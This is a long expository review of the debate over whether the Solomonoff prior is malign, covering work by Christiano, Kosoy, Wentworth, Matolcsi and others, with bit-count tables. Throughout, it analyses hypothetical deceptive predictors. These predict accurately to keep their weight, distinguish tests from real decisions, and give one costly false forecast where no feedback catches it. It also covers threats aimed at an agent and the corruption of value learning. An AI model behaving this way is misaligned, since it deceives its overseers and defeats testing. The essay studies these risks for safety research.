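Christiano questioned the two rows about the simulators' decisions, which total 20 bits. That implies that only one civilisation in a million would try to influence predictions in this way, which he found surprisingly low, though not indefensible. Cohen explained that his 5 bits for betrayal assumed that 31 out of 32 civilisations trying to control their output would do so to survive. They would believe that their world existed only because someone was running their program, and that this person would stop once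 it made an error. Christiano thought this belief would be a metaphysical mistake. In his view, the simulators live in every program that contains them and care about the total weight behind their message, so the fate of one program matters little.

Christiano also thought the comparison was unfair to the simulators. If the honest program may search many universes for important decisions, a malign one may search them for a message. Civilisations that wanted to influence the prior would build beacons that such a search could easily find, and Christiano expected "a deliberate message" to be simpler to specify than "an important decision". Cohen agreed that such a search would save many bits over the first three rows, but he pointed out that the program would also need rules for choosing between beacons and for turning their physical form into bits. He tentatively guessed that the two searches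 were within 8 to 15 bits of each other.

The invented comparison between a 610-bit malign hypothesis and a 700-bit intended one leaves out Cohen's honest program. The malign hypothesis uses 410 bits to specify a universe and an output channel, and 200 to single out the target. The honest program needs the same 200 bits plus the direct instruction, so it beats the malign hypothesis if the instruction takes fewer than 410 bits, or about 51 bytes. Nobody knows whether 51 bytes are enough to define an important decision.

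*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* gives a reason to think that the instruction can't be much longer than the simulators' own physics. Intelligent life fills Adversaria, Wyeth's name for the simulators' universe, so anyone with a program for Adversaria needs few extra bits to describe intelligence. An honest program could run Adversaria just to get that description, then use it to find predictors in other universes. In the example, this program would beat the malign hypothesis if extracting and using the description took fewer than the 60 bits that the malign hypothesis needs for its output channel. Adversaria's inhabitants might try to tamper with the extracted description, but they would have to anticipate a quite different use of their universe.

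Christiano accepts that the best honest hypothesis probably looks for important data in some such way. He thinks that if the simulators' channels then have more weight than the direct instruction, the simulators can copy its predictions and control every important decision. If the channels have less weight, the simulators could still control a few decisions, but only by ignoring the rest. For example, simulators who were 7 bits behind could make up the difference by concentrating on about one decision in 128.

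### Demands on the simulators' universe

Wyeth's doubts concern the number of conditions that must hold more than any single estimate. Adversaria must have a short program that produces intelligent life without describing it. Life probably has to appear fairly early, because specifying a very late time can take many bits. Adversaria's civilisation also needs enough computing power for its simulations and a strong desire to influence other universes. Wyeth suspects that this desire rests on a philosophical mistake. If other civilisations have the same plan, they may all have to coordinate, although none of them can compute the prior they hope to influence.

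The user's universe, Predictoria, must also meet conditions. It must be computable and preferably simple, since Adversaria would otherwise have to run far more simulations to include it. People there must be able to reason about Adversaria, at least approximately. Wyeth thinks that even if all these conditions hold, Adversaria does not start far ahead of the alternatives.

A long list of conditions can reduce the simulators' weight less than one might expect. Suppose six conditions on Adversaria each have a one-in-ten chance of being met, independently of the others. Together they reduce the simulators' weight by about 20 bits. This would reverse a lead of 14 bits but only cut a lead of 90 bits to 70. To overcome a large lead, at least one condition would have to fail in almost every simple universe.

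Wyeth's suspicion about motives could have that effect, because advanced civilisations might all notice the same philosophical mistake. Christiano told Cohen that he was mainly unsure whether any sophisticated civilisation would want to interfere. He thought the answer might depend on how the user's predictor works and how much reasoning it has time to do. If the predictor cannot reason about what a civilisation would decide, that civilisation would gain little by deciding to interfere.

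### Reasoning about an uncomputable prior

In 2024 nostalgebraist asked which universes the simulators are supposed to search. A universe where people use the exact Solomonoff prior is not computable, so no program can simulate it. People in a computable universe can use only an approximation. The simulators could study the approximation, but the argument is about their weight in the exact prior, and nobody had shown that influence over one gives influence over the other.

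A practical approximation probably favours fast programs, because nobody can wait for a program to simulate an entire universe. The simulators' program is short but extremely slow, so it would have little weight in such an approximation. nostalgebraist concluded that simulators can affect the exact prior but can't reason about it well enough to steer it, and that they can't affect the practical approximations they are able to reason about.

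The simulators would also have trouble simulating themselves. To see how a user's calculation treats their hypothesis, they would have to simulate a universe containing a computer that runs their own program. Each layer runs more slowly than the one outside it, because the outer universe also contains galaxies and other things that do nothing for the calculation. By the time the inner copy of the simulators prints a bit that the user reads, the outer simulators will have passed that moment long ago and can no longer change the bit.

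Several commenters replied that the simulators could skip most of this. One imagined ten experts advising a government. An expert can guess which signals officials will trust and where the other nine are weak, and can exploit both without building a copy of the government. Another imagined people who each receive different measurements of the same pyramid. Anyone good at geometry who knows which measurements each person has can work out who can calculate its volume. Simulators might likewise predict how competent reasoners would behave without simulating their thoughts step by step.

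nostalgebraist answered with an analogy from applied mathematics. Sometimes a small correction to an idealised model changes its results only slightly, and sometimes it changes them completely. A wing moving through air has a thin layer of slowed air around it. A model that leaves out this layer can be badly wrong about the forces on the wing, however thin the layer is. The simulators' approximate prior contains other simulators with a cruder approximation, who must think about simulators with a cruder one still. The errors might grow with each layer until the outermost predictions are useless.

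The commenter who had described the experts gave chess programs as a counterexample. A chess program looks ahead to its opponent's reply, its own answer to that reply, and so on. It can treat the deepest moves as random and still play well. This shows that crude inner layers need not spoil the result. But unlike a chess program, which gets feedback from winning or losing, simulators never learn whether their predictions about the user were right.

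Others discussed reflective oracles, a mathematical device Christiano worked on that lets programs reason about programs that reason about them. When no definite answer would be consistent, the oracle answers at random. One commenter thought this would turn any message into noise. For example, if a civilisation always does the opposite of what the oracle predicts, the only consistent prediction is a coin flip. Someone replied that civilisations with a message to send need not behave like that. If 2^100 actions are possible but only two are consistent with the oracle's predictions, even a random choice between those two gives 99 bits of information about what the civilisation will do. Both sides wanted a formal model of the situation but did not have one.

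The simulators can carry out part of their plan without knowing the exact prior, because their hypothesis gains weight whenever it prints the right data, whether or not they can calculate how much. They can't calculate exactly how their weight compares with their rivals', which would help them choose whom to target and when to lie. Uncomputability should therefore make their manipulation less efficient. It stops them altogether only if the errors compound as nostalgebraist fears, or if the user's data depend on the exact prior in a way that no program can reproduce.

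In the same discussion, nostalgebraist gave a different reason for doubting that anyone would try to manipulate the prior. If simulators and users all live in computable universes and are all trying to work out which one they are in, a civilisation that decides to manipulate others should expect civilisations that reason the same way to manipulate it. All of them would be better off leaving the prior alone, which would make it safe to use.

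A defender of the argument largely agreed but thought that some reasoners might naively act on the most probable hypotheses without asking whether someone had arranged for those hypotheses to look probable. A civilisation that knew it would never be that naive could manipulate such reasoners without fearing the same treatment. nostalgebraist's symmetry therefore protects civilisations from one another, but it doesn't protect an AI that applies the prior mechanically.

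### What the error bound allows

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth thought the prior's guarantees were a reason to doubt the whole argument. In any computable world, a Solomonoff predictor eventually predicts as well as the best program for that world. Simulators who keep giving false predictions lose their weight, so they cannot have lasting influence. Wentworth concluded that the problem must go away if people give the predictor enough data before asking it for output, although nobody can calculate how much is enough.

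The invented comparison showed that the error bound allows a lie that adds 90 bits to the predictor's log loss. Suppose only two hypotheses fit the data, the malign one at 610 bits and the intended one at 700, and each predicts every bit with certainty. The predictor's log loss then adds up as follows.

| Period | Log loss (bits) |
|---|---|
| All the data before the betrayal | 610 |
| The bit that the simulators falsify | 90 |
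| All the data after the betrayal | 0 |
| Total | 700 |

Without the malign hypothesis, the predictor's total loss would also be 700 bits, all of it from learning the intended hypothesis. The simulators' shorter program lets the predictor learn the data with 90 bits less loss, but their lie adds 90 bits of loss at a time they choose.

The simulators could also spread the 90 bits over many lies. If half of the malign weight supports a false value and half supports the true one, the predictor gives each value a probability of about one half. Observing the true value then adds one bit to the predictor's loss and reduces the simulators' lead to 89 bits. They could do this about 90 times before losing their lead. Several civilisations with programs between 610 and 700 bits long could also take turns lying, but their lies could not add more than 90 bits to that loss in total, so Wentworth is right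 that the influence must run out.

Training the predictor for longer before the important decision, as Wentworth proposed, would not reduce the malign hypotheses' lead, because malign and benign hypotheses predict the extra data equally well.

Wentworth himself pointed out that the guarantee applies only to computable worlds. The Solomonoff predictor is not computable, so the guarantee need not hold when the predictor's output affects the data. This happens with AIXI, whose actions change what it observes, and with self-fulfilling forecasts. Someone could even run a copy of the predictor and then arrange the opposite of what it predicts. Wentworth inferred that the prior is malign only in certain environments, and he expected a good theory of agents that are part of their world to remove the problem.

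The 90-bit betrayal, however, could happen in a fully computable world where nobody acts on the predictor's forecasts. A feedback loop gives the simulators a reason to lie, since they gain nothing from a forecast that affects nothing. Christiano likewise doubted that computability was the main issue. He thought a reasoner who used ordinary mathematics to estimate features of the universal prior could be vulnerable even if both the reasoner and its universe were computable.

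### Decisions without feedback

Christiano replied to Wentworth that malign behaviour requires only that the user gets no feedback on some important decisions and that the simulators can recognise those decisions. The simulators can then predict accurately everywhere else and keep their weight. Christiano agreed that if users got feedback on every important decision and had time to recover from any catastrophe, it would not matter whether the prior was malign.

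If a shop uses the predictor to set tomorrow's prices, it will discover a false forecast the next day. The malign hypothesis will then lose its lead, and the shop will have had only one bad day of trading. Someone who asks whether an unfamiliar program is safe to run may discover the error too late. Some forecasts are never tested at all. If the predictor forecasts that a plan would end in disaster, and people drop the plan for that reason, they never find out whether the forecast was right. The error bound counts only predictions that the predictor can compare with what happened, so the simulators can lie about such a plan without their hypothesis losing any weight.

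Wentworth thought the idea of feedback came closer to the central issue than his own explanation had, but he understood it differently, as a question of whether people could tell which decision was correct. If they could, they could put examples into the training data and refute the malign hypotheses before relying on the predictor. Catastrophes would then be less central, because people could find out that the predictor was wrong without waiting for a real catastrophe.

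Christiano answered that people must also find the relevant examples in advance. One method is adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make a system behave badly and train it on the correct responses. If they miss the inputs that matter, the first one the system receives in use could be fatal, even if anyone shown it beforehand could have given the right answer. He thought it was more realistic that many systems would first receive such inputs at about the same time than that there would be a single first input.

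Simulators would make this search especially hard, because they are trying to tell real decisions from tests. A test refutes their hypothesis only if they mistake it for a real decision, or if lying is valuable enough to them to risk that it is a test. Wentworth's remedy might still work when developers can produce tests indistinguishable from the real decision, but it is hardest to apply to decisions that nobody has faced before.

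### Induction with cut-offs

In 2025 two commenters on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* debated whether the same error bound would protect a computable predictor. One proposed giving equal weight to all programs of a fixed length N and discarding any that run longer than time T. Short programs still get more weight under this rule. A 610-bit program leaves N − 610 bits unused, and each way of filling them counts as a separate program, so the 610-bit program gets 2^90 times the weight of a 700-bit one.

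The proposer said this predictor keeps the main properties of Solomonoff induction. For any program P short and fast enough to be included, the predictor's total log loss over all the data exceeds P's by at most about the length of P. The proposer expected the predictor to behave sanely and thought the bound was a reason to trust its predictions.

The other commenter objected that the time limit would usually exclude our universe, which takes enormous computation to run, so the predictor would have no true hypothesis to find. It would search through a vast number of programs for one that happened to predict well, and might find a more efficient learning program with its own prior. If that program also had goals, it could predict accurately until it chose to give a false prediction. The commenter offered to pay perhaps $400 for a post explaining how error bounds could rule this out.

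The proposer replied to the complaint about the missing universe by saying that science outside particle physics also relies on approximations that take little computation. The proposer also doubted that a learning program would ever win, because a general learner that ends up running some predictor P is almost never the shortest way to write P. This claim is reasonable because a learner has to discover P from the data. If P is equally long in the learner's language, the errors the learner makes along the way add about as many bits as writing P out would. The learner's total therefore exceeds P's by roughly the length of the learner itself.

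That reasoning fails if the learner's own language can describe the world more briefly than the original machine's. Suppose P takes 700 bits on the original machine but only 350 in the language of a learner that is 300 bits long. The learner's length and its errors then total 650 bits, 50 fewer than P. Xu's programs wrapped in "exec" win in the same way.

The second commenter was right about the bound. Like the original, it limits the sum of the errors over all the data but does not restrict when they happen. If a 610-bit malign program and a 700-bit honest one both run within the time limit, the 90-bit lie is still possible. The time limit may exclude a program that has to run a universe of simulators, but it would not exclude a fast learner that had developed goals. The proposer also acknowledged that the bound assumes programs can only print predictions, while on a real computer they might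 try to interfere with the hardware.

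## Whether malign hypotheses dominate beliefs about experience but not about values

Simulators gain nothing from a false prediction unless it changes what somebody does. An agent could therefore be almost certain that it lives in a simulation without benefiting the simulators, as long as it did not act on that belief. Christiano suggested this to Kosoy in their exchange under Wentworth's review of Xu's post. He wrote that malign hypotheses dominate the posterior (the weights on hypotheses after accounting for the evidence) for his experiences, "but not for things I consider morally valuable". He was asking whether any method that judges policies by their consequences would be safe, and added that he might have misunderstood her theory.

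### Two questions for one set of hypotheses

Earlier in the exchange, Christiano had said that ruling out malign hypotheses probably requires a "decision-theoretic approach". He thought they would otherwise keep the large benefit of the anthropic update, even if they lost their advantage over bridge rules. The agent he had in mind starts with a utility function, a numerical measure of how good each outcome is, and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. It uses Solomonoff induction only to find out how its decisions are connected with utility. Something like the universal prior would still be part of the definition of utility, but it would no longer refer to the agent's own experiences.

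Christiano did not spell out the argument behind his remark, but one possible reconstruction compares predicting experience with choosing a policy. An agent predicting what it will see next considers every place where its present observations occur, weights each place, and checks what follows there. Simulators can gain a lot of weight by writing a copy of the observations somewhere easy to locate. An agent choosing a policy considers what the policy would change in every world where something carries it out. Making a copy easier to locate does not change how much good or harm depends on what that copy does.

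Running more copies does not help the simulators much with the second question either. Suppose they have 1,000 units of value to give as rewards. They could run one simulation in which all 1,000 units depend on the agent's choice, or a million simulations in which a thousandth of a unit depends on it in each. Running a million makes the agent far more confident that it is simulated, but its policy still controls only 1,000 units in total.

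### A choice worth 10^12 units

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent is 99.9 percent sure it is in a simulation. The simulators want it to hand over control of its world. If it is not simulated, 10^12 units of value depend on its choice, and if it is simulated, only one unit does.

| | Probability | Units that depend on the choice | Probability times units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not simulated | 0.001 | 10^12 | 10^9 |
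| Simulated | 0.999 | 1 | about 1 |

The agent gives up about one expected unit by refusing and protects a billion, so it should refuse, even though it expects refusing to turn out badly 999 times in 1,000. The simulators could change this decision only by making more than about a billion units depend on it.

People make similar choices when they insure their houses against fires they do not expect. In a separate exchange with Christiano, Kosoy accepted this reasoning for an agent that already knows what it values. She noted that the reasoning doesn't require an unusual decision theory. If the agent's choice makes much less difference under the simulation hypotheses than under the ordinary ones, the ordinary ones can determine the choice despite their lower probability.

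### Matolcsi's bet

Matolcsi reaches a similar conclusion about his own life in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case*. While writing the post, he thought he was probably in a solipsist simulation, so he saw a decent chance that when he finished, a message would appear in the sky thanking him for his work before the simulators switched him off. He would still refuse a $100 bet with a friend that the message would appear.

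His reason is that the value of the money depends on his situation. It would be worthless if he were about to disappear. In a simulation of the whole Earth, he could use it to help other simulated people, whose suffering and joy are real. It would be worth the most outside any simulation, where it might help humanity survive and go on to control vast resources. A bet on the message would pay out only when the money was useless, so he would turn it down however likely he thought the message was.

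Matolcsi concludes that probabilities are "cursed", but that nearly everything returns to normal once people replace them with betting odds based on expected value. He bets as if he lived in the real world, but gives a little weight to simulations whose outcome might influence the people running them. He thinks the biggest cause of the disaster in his Oracle story was that people asked for the probability of the President's approval without weighting it by the importance of the decision.

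This does restore ordinary behavior for someone with Matolcsi's values. He cares about everyone's welfare, gives more weight to larger numbers of people, and judges that real worlds contain far more of what matters than simulations do. His argument needs all of these assumptions, and it also needs the odds not to be too extreme.

### When the odds exceed the stakes

A probability of 99.9 percent corresponds to a lead of only about 10 bits. In the earlier invented comparison, the 610-bit malign hypothesis led the 700-bit intended one by 90 bits, which gives odds of about 10^27 to 1. At those odds, the unsimulated case in the example contributes about 10^12 × 10^(−27), or 10^(−15) units, so the agent chooses based on the single unit at stake in the simulation. An agent that estimates where it is and then weights each possibility by its stakes is therefore safe only while the ratio of unsimulated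 to simulated stakes exceeds the odds that it is in a simulation.

Christiano's remark makes more sense as a claim about updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to choose the policy for responding to its observations that would have the best total results. The total includes the policy's effects everywhere it is carried out, with each world weighted by its prior probability. The agent does not first use its observations to calculate how likely it is to be in each place.

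Kosoy asked why his remark should be true. She guessed that he was thinking of updateless decision theory, and said that in that case it was "sort of true". She added that infra-Bayesian physicalism, the theory Filan interviewed her about, formalizes updateless decision theory and adds detail about what the utility function takes as input. An agent using her theory has no subjective expectations in the usual sense, only an equation for evaluating policies.

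The same invented comparison illustrates how much this change might help. The bits for the bridge rule, the output channel and singling out the target all serve to locate the observations. If the agent weights whole worlds and ignores how easily it can locate itself in them, only the bits for specifying the universes count.

| | Predicting the next observation | Weighing what a policy changes |
|---|---|---|
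| Intended hypothesis | 400 + 300 = 700 bits | 400 bits |
| Malign hypothesis | 350 + 60 + 200 = 610 bits | 350 bits |
| Simulators' lead | 90 bits, about 10^27 to 1 | 50 bits, about 10^15 to 1 |

With 10^12 units at stake in the real world and one in the simulators' universe, the simulators' lead falls by a factor of about 10^12. But their universe is still 50 bits simpler, so it would outweigh the real world by a factor of about 1,000. If the two universes were equally simple, as Wei Dai supposed in his comparison, the real world would outweigh theirs by a factor of 10^12.

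The malign hypothesis can even have more influence over values than over predictions. When the target was hard to single out, the hypothesis was 30 bits behind and had little influence on predictions. But its universe would still be 50 bits simpler, so an agent that weighted worlds by simplicity would give that universe the same large weight as before. Christiano's claim is therefore plausible when the simulators' advantage comes mainly from locating the observations in fewer bits, but much less secure when their universe is itself far simpler than ours.

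### Rewards in the outer universe

The example assumed that only one unit depended on what the simulated agent did. But the simulators might control a whole universe and could promise some of it to agents that obey them. With the original odds, a credible offer of 10^10 units would be worth ten times as much as everything the agent could protect by refusing. A threat to do 10^10 units of harm would have the same effect.

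In a footnote, Matolcsi grants that simulated people might receive very large rewards in the outer universe, and that a good decision in a big simulation could matter more than one in a small real world. But he argues that deciding well matters even more if one lives, unsimulated, in a universe as large as the simulators'. If that universe contains 10^21 units, even a one-in-a-billion chance of living in it unsimulated and controlling its future would be worth 10^12 expected units, more than the 10^10 offered.

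This reply works for an agent that does not know how large its universe is. But an agent may have good evidence that its universe, if real, is small. That evidence is misleading only if the agent is simulated, so the agent cannot assume that it lives unsimulated in a large universe. Matolcsi presents his conclusion as a first approximation, based on the judgement that real worlds are together much bigger than simulated ones.

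The figure of 10^12 is also open to doubt. The usual case for making influence on the long-term future the main moral priority assumes that people alive now are very early in the history of a civilisation that could fill the accessible universe, or at least the Earth's future, with life. Carlsmith (2022) argues in *A Stranger Priority?* that simulation arguments, along with other reasoning from one's own existence as an observer, challenge this assumption. If such reasoning cut the value expected in the unsimulated case by a factor of a million, the simulators would need to offer only about 1,000 units.

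A defence based on enormous stakes can also resemble Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny probability of an extremely large reward decides everything. Carlsmith mentions that a critic has accused people who focus on existential risk of falling for it. A chance of one in a thousand is large enough to take seriously. But if the simulators are 90 bits ahead, an agent that refuses them is relying on a chance of about one in 10^27, so someone who distrusts tiny probabilities would have to distrust this refusal as well. They could also reject the simulators' offers of large rewards if the simulators were unlikely to exist, but in the malign prior argument the agent is almost certain that they do.

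### When the agent values its own experience

Christiano's distinction does not protect an agent whose values concern only what it will experience. Suppose a selfish agent is 99.9 percent confident that it is in a simulation. If it would gain one unit of pleasure from obeying in a simulation and one unit from refusing in the real world, it has 999 times as much reason to obey. Its future pleasure depends on where its observations come from, and malign hypotheses have their greatest advantage on that question.

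AIXI is in the same position because its reward arrives with its observations. A system that only predicts has no values to weigh against its predictions. Its users may have such values, but if they ask it what they will observe, they will get the simulators' answer.

Matolcsi finds selfishness confusing here and says he has no good answers. He suspects that the ordinary notion might be incoherent, since it is unclear which of many copies a selfish person should care about. His best guess is that a selfish person should help humanity keep control of the future and should make deals for a share of its wealth. They might then use that wealth to run happy simulations of their earlier self. This would align a selfish person with the altruists only if that person counts the simulations as part of their own life.

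### When the agent has to learn what to value

The 10^12 example took the units of value as given, but an AI might have to infer what people want from its observations. Kosoy argued in the separate exchange with Christiano that simulators would interfere with this process. In her example, an AI uses inverse reinforcement learning, a method of inferring someone's goals from their behaviour. A superintelligence called Mu persuades the AI that the person it has been watching is really a "muman", a being that only pretends to be human and whose true values resemble Mu's. The AI then pursues the wrong values, however much is at stake in the real world.

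Christiano agreed. He wrote that updateless decision theory would fix some problems, but that something like the universal prior plays a role in every credible proposal for recovering a utility function. He repeated the warning when he described his decision-theoretic approach. He thought the agent would again be vulnerable, with or without bridge rules, if designers defined utility by applying Solomonoff induction to the agent's experiences, for example to learn what a human wants.

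Another participant could not see why this was a problem, because Mu can tamper only with the AIs that it simulates. If every copy of the AI behaved as though it were outside a simulation, the simulated copies would learn false values, but the real one would learn the values of the real human. But the designers would have to specify formally which hypotheses the AI should ignore, and nobody knows how to define a simulation hypothesis precisely enough. The participant accepted this answer. Kosoy expects the same obstacle in building an "atheist prior".

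*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* describes a more extreme case, Christiano's suggestion that a desperate enough humanity might use the Solomonoff prior to construct a utility function that would control the entire future. Simulators would have strong reason to influence that function, so Xu expects it to represent the values of some simulated universe. If simulators with different aims bargained with each other, it might still include a fraction of human values. Large stakes make the outcome worse in this case because they attract simulators and because the agent has no independent values with which to resist them.

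### Where the decision problem comes from

In 2025, commenters on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* argued about whether any decision theory could help. One thought that malign priors were more a problem of decision than of belief. In this commenter's view, simulators will simulate an agent only if they expect to influence it, so the agent can adopt a policy of ignoring them, and simulators who foresee this will not simulate it. The commenter compared this with logical decision theory, under which an agent treats its choice as also determining any accurate prediction of that choice.

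Another commenter replied that an agent can't apply a decision theory without a description of its situation, which its beliefs provide. If simulators have already shaped those beliefs, a better decision theory won't correct them. The agent would treat malign hypotheses as ordinary beliefs about the world and might not notice that simulators were involved. Its model of the world could start predicting that nearly every available action leads to a loss of 10^10 units.

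The first commenter tried to state the idea more formally. Let q be the real world, and let q′ be a world where simulators reproduce everything the agent has observed in order to influence it. The prior is malign for this agent if q′ is more probable than q given the observations. But the probability of q′ depends on how the agent decides. If the agent decides without taking the simulation into account, the simulators gain nothing by creating q′, and its probability falls to zero. The critic asked what "without taking the simulation into account" could mean for an agent that has to rely on its own model of the world. The first commenter admitted that nobody had formalised this way of deciding.

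Refusing in advance could work against simulators who model this agent and respond to its policy. Kosoy recommends that people who study potential simulators make a similar commitment. But the probability is exactly zero only if every simulator predicts the agent correctly and has no other reason to run the simulation. Simulators who target a broad class of agents might include this one even if they knew that some members would refuse. The critic is also right that the agent needs to recognise the offer. If its model predicts a disaster without showing that simulators would cause it, the agent cannot tell blackmail from an ordinary warning.

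An updateless agent depends less on its beliefs about where it is, but it still needs prior weights for worlds. The reader who compared the simulators' influence to a trade argued that the simulators could exploit mistakes in those weights whatever decision theory the agent used. If the prior exaggerates the importance of the simulators' universe a thousandfold, an updateless agent might give up nearly 1,000 units in its own world to gain one in theirs. An agent that follows causal decision theory, which considers only what its own act will cause, would not make this trade. But the simulators can still run so many simulations of that agent that it expects to be in one, where obeying them would cause the reward.

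Wyeth answered that a causal agent makes concessions only to the universe it believes it is in, and that experience should correct a mistaken belief, since the agent learns something as soon as a promised reward fails to arrive. He noted that threats could stay credible for longer, because an obedient agent never tests them. The commenter objected that the simulators might ask for something irreversible before giving the reward. The commenter has the stronger case on this point. A different decision theory changes how an agent responds to the weights of worlds, but it does not determine what those weights should be.

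### The prior as a measure of importance

One response is to deny that the weights of worlds can be mistaken in the ordinary sense. Some people who think that all computable worlds exist treat the prior as a measure of how much each world matters to them. On this reading, the welfare of a world's inhabitants counts for more if the world has a shorter program, even though worlds with longer programs are equally real. This would fit Christiano's description of a utility function that contains something like the universal prior.

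The idea is related to UDASSA, short for the universal distribution plus the absolute self-selection assumption. Wei Dai originated it on a mailing list in the late 1990s and has since rejected it. UDASSA weights individual moments of experience by program length, as does the proposal that Matolcsi discusses. One can interpret the weight as the probability of having that experience or as how much the experience matters.

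If moments matter more when they are easier to locate, the separation between experience and value disappears. The simulators' easily specified location then makes the simulated agent's welfare more important, as well as making it more likely that the agent is there. In the invented comparison, this would restore the full 90-bit lead, so one unit of welfare for the simulated agent would count as much as about 10^27 units for the real one. Weighting only whole worlds would leave the lead at 50 bits. It therefore makes a large practical difference whether one accepts Matolcsi's view that simplicity is an intuitive weight for universes but a "wacky" one for moments.

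UDASSA's main attraction is that it can handle infinite worlds, where ordinary expected values may be undefined. Carlsmith discusses an infinite row of numbered rooms, each containing an identical man called Joe. The Joes cannot all have equal weight, just as infinitely many hypotheses cannot. Suppose a program finds each Joe by giving his room number in binary, and each extra digit cuts his weight to a third on the chosen machine. The weights then add up to a finite total, and the infinitely many Joes in rooms numbered above a million together get about 0.03 percent of it.

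The drawback is that some Joes count for much more than others. The number 10 has four binary digits and the number 1 has only one, so the Joe in room 1 has 27 times the weight of the Joe in room 10. Carlsmith thinks it would be strange to expect so strongly to be in room 1 merely because its number is short. He gives the example of someone who wakes once in room 1 and once in room 2, without remembering either waking during the other. By these weights, the person has a 75 percent chance of being in room 1. A bet that wins $30 in room 1 and loses $70 in room 2 would then look worth taking, with an expected gain of $5, but a person who accepts it at both wakings loses $40 in total.

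Interpreting the weights as degrees of concern avoids claiming that room numbers determine where someone is likely to be. Carlsmith finds the result ethically dubious because it could mean giving the Joe in room 1 a lollipop instead of saving the arm of the Joe in room 100. Both men are equally real, and they differ only in how briefly an arbitrary machine can specify their rooms. He compares this to giving extra weight to the interests of people in green hats. Someone could hold such values consistently, but the people who counted for less would suffer just as much.

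Carlsmith also doubts that anyone knows what UDASSA implies in a realistic case. Room numbers are only an illustration. The shortest program might locate people by their position, by their distance from something conspicuous, or by a feature nobody has thought of, and it might not describe the world and the location separately. He knows of no analysis that works out, even roughly, what UDASSA implies about whether we live in a universe whose inhabitants want to simulate us.

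## Whether dropping the first-person viewpoint removes the problem

Kosoy thinks the simulators have an advantage because hypotheses must predict one agent's observations. She proposes letting hypotheses describe the world and leaving the agent to find itself in it. The general problem of learning about a world that contains the learner is called "naturalised induction". In her interview with Filan, Kosoy credits the name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where she was a research associate. She mentions Orseau and Ring's earlier attempt, *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, but says it had problems and that they did little to follow it up.

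Kosoy's own attempt, written with Alexander Appel, is *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2021), which changes how an agent represents uncertainty, what its hypotheses describe and what it can value.

### Sets of probabilities

An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives each event one probability. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions, without specifying which is more likely. This kind of ignorance is called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight. nLab's *infra-Bayesianism* traces the use of such sets to imprecise probability theory, where they are called "credal sets".

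Suppose an agent knows only that a coin lands heads with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6. Someone offers it a bet that wins 10 units on heads and loses 5 on tails. A Bayesian who averages over the range uses 0.4, expects to gain 1 unit and accepts. An infra-Bayesian agent judges the bet by the worst case, 0.2, where the expected loss is 2 units, and declines.

Kosoy told Filan that averaging would give up the main benefit of using a set of distributions. If the true distribution is anywhere in the set, the agent can expect to do at least as well as it would under the worst distribution in the set. Using a set suits an agent that is part of its world, because the agent can't hold a complete description of something larger than itself but can describe some regularities and leave the rest open.

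### Which programs the world runs

A physicalist hypothesis is a joint belief about the physical state of the universe and the output of every program. Someone who runs an unfamiliar program on a computer doesn't know its output or what number will appear on the screen, but knows that the two will match. Kosoy and Appel use links like this to define what it means for the universe to run a program.

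Take a program that can output only 0 or 1. The agent imagines a world in which the output is 0 and another in which it is 1. If the two worlds look completely different, the universe is certainly running the program. If they look the same, the agent has no evidence that it is. In between, the probability depends on how far the two distributions over physical states differ:

d = ½ Σ |P₀(x) − P₁(x)|, summed over all physical states x.

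If a lamp comes on with probability 0.9 when the output is 1 and 0.3 when it is 0, then d is 0.6. The universe therefore runs the program with a probability of at least 0.6. A more detailed description of the world might reveal further effects of the program and so raise this bound.

Kosoy and Appel call the general version of this calculation the bridge transform. It works only if the agent has Knightian uncertainty about what programs output. With ordinary Bayesian hypotheses, more or less every program would count as running all the time. In Kosoy's example, an agent that is certain what 2 + 2 equals has no alternative answer to compare it with, so the universe always counts as running the sum.

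### The robot's camera without a bridge rule

A Cartesian robot needs a bridge rule to find its camera, but a physicalist robot uses its own source code, the program that chooses its next action from its past observations and actions. It checks whether the room runs that program, and on what input.

Suppose the robot wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red wall. The robot imagines that its code responds to an image of a red wall by raising the left arm, and then imagines that the code raises the right arm instead. If the room would look different in the two cases under the hypothesis, then something in the room is running the robot's code on that image, so the hypothesis predicts that the robot will see the wall.

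The wiring that connects the sensor, the computer and the arm is already part of the room's physics, so the hypothesis contains no separate instruction for finding the camera. The robot has access to its own source code, so the code adds nothing to the hypothesis. A second robot across the room can use the same hypothesis and look for its own code.

This also removes the strange belief about the towel. For a physicalist agent, a law of physics that changed when all the pixels went black would have to specify one computer and what it is calculating. Kosoy and Appel estimate that this adds about as much complexity as the agent's source code contains, so if the agent's program were a million bits long, the law would be about a million bits longer.

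### The 90-bit lead

Kosoy and Appel leave open how to define a simplicity prior for physicalist hypotheses, so the invented comparison can only illustrate what might change. The intended hypothesis took 700 bits, including 300 for the bridge rule. The malign hypothesis took 610 bits, including 60 for the output channel and 200 for singling out the target.

Removing only the bridge rule would reduce the intended hypothesis to 400 bits and put it 210 bits ahead. This would be unfair to the simulators, because their output channel also connects a universe with the agent's data. A physicalist agent looks for its own code, which it can find wherever the simulators run it, so the channel's 60 bits are no longer needed either.

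The 200 bits for the target may or may not remain, depending on how many targets the simulators can simulate. Under the Solomonoff prior, simulators who predict for many users must divide their weight among those users. Under physicalism, the test is whether the simulators' universe runs this agent's code on the observations the agent has had. Suppose the simulators have a list of 2^200 equally attractive targets. If they can simulate only one, the chance that they choose this agent is 2^(−200), which has the same effect as 200 extra bits. Each doubling of the number they can simulate removes one bit.

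| Targets simulated | Intended hypothesis (bits) | Malign hypothesis (bits) | Simulators' position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 350 + 200 = 550 | 150 bits behind |
| 2^150 | 400 | 350 + 50 = 400 | Level |
| All 2^200 | 400 | 350 | 50 bits ahead |

The anthropic update still helps the simulators shorten their list. If it reduced the list to 2^170 targets, they would need only 2^120 simulations to match our universe's weight. But once they can simulate everyone on the list, shortening it further doesn't help them. Their lead is then at most 50 bits, the amount by which their universe is simpler than ours.

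Simulating everything can also be self-defeating. Kosoy and Appel point out that a hypothesis loses influence over the agent's policy if it predicts too many copies of the agent with different experiences, because if the universe runs the agent's code on nearly every possible history, nearly everything happens whatever the agent does. They allow that agents with some unusual values would be exceptions.

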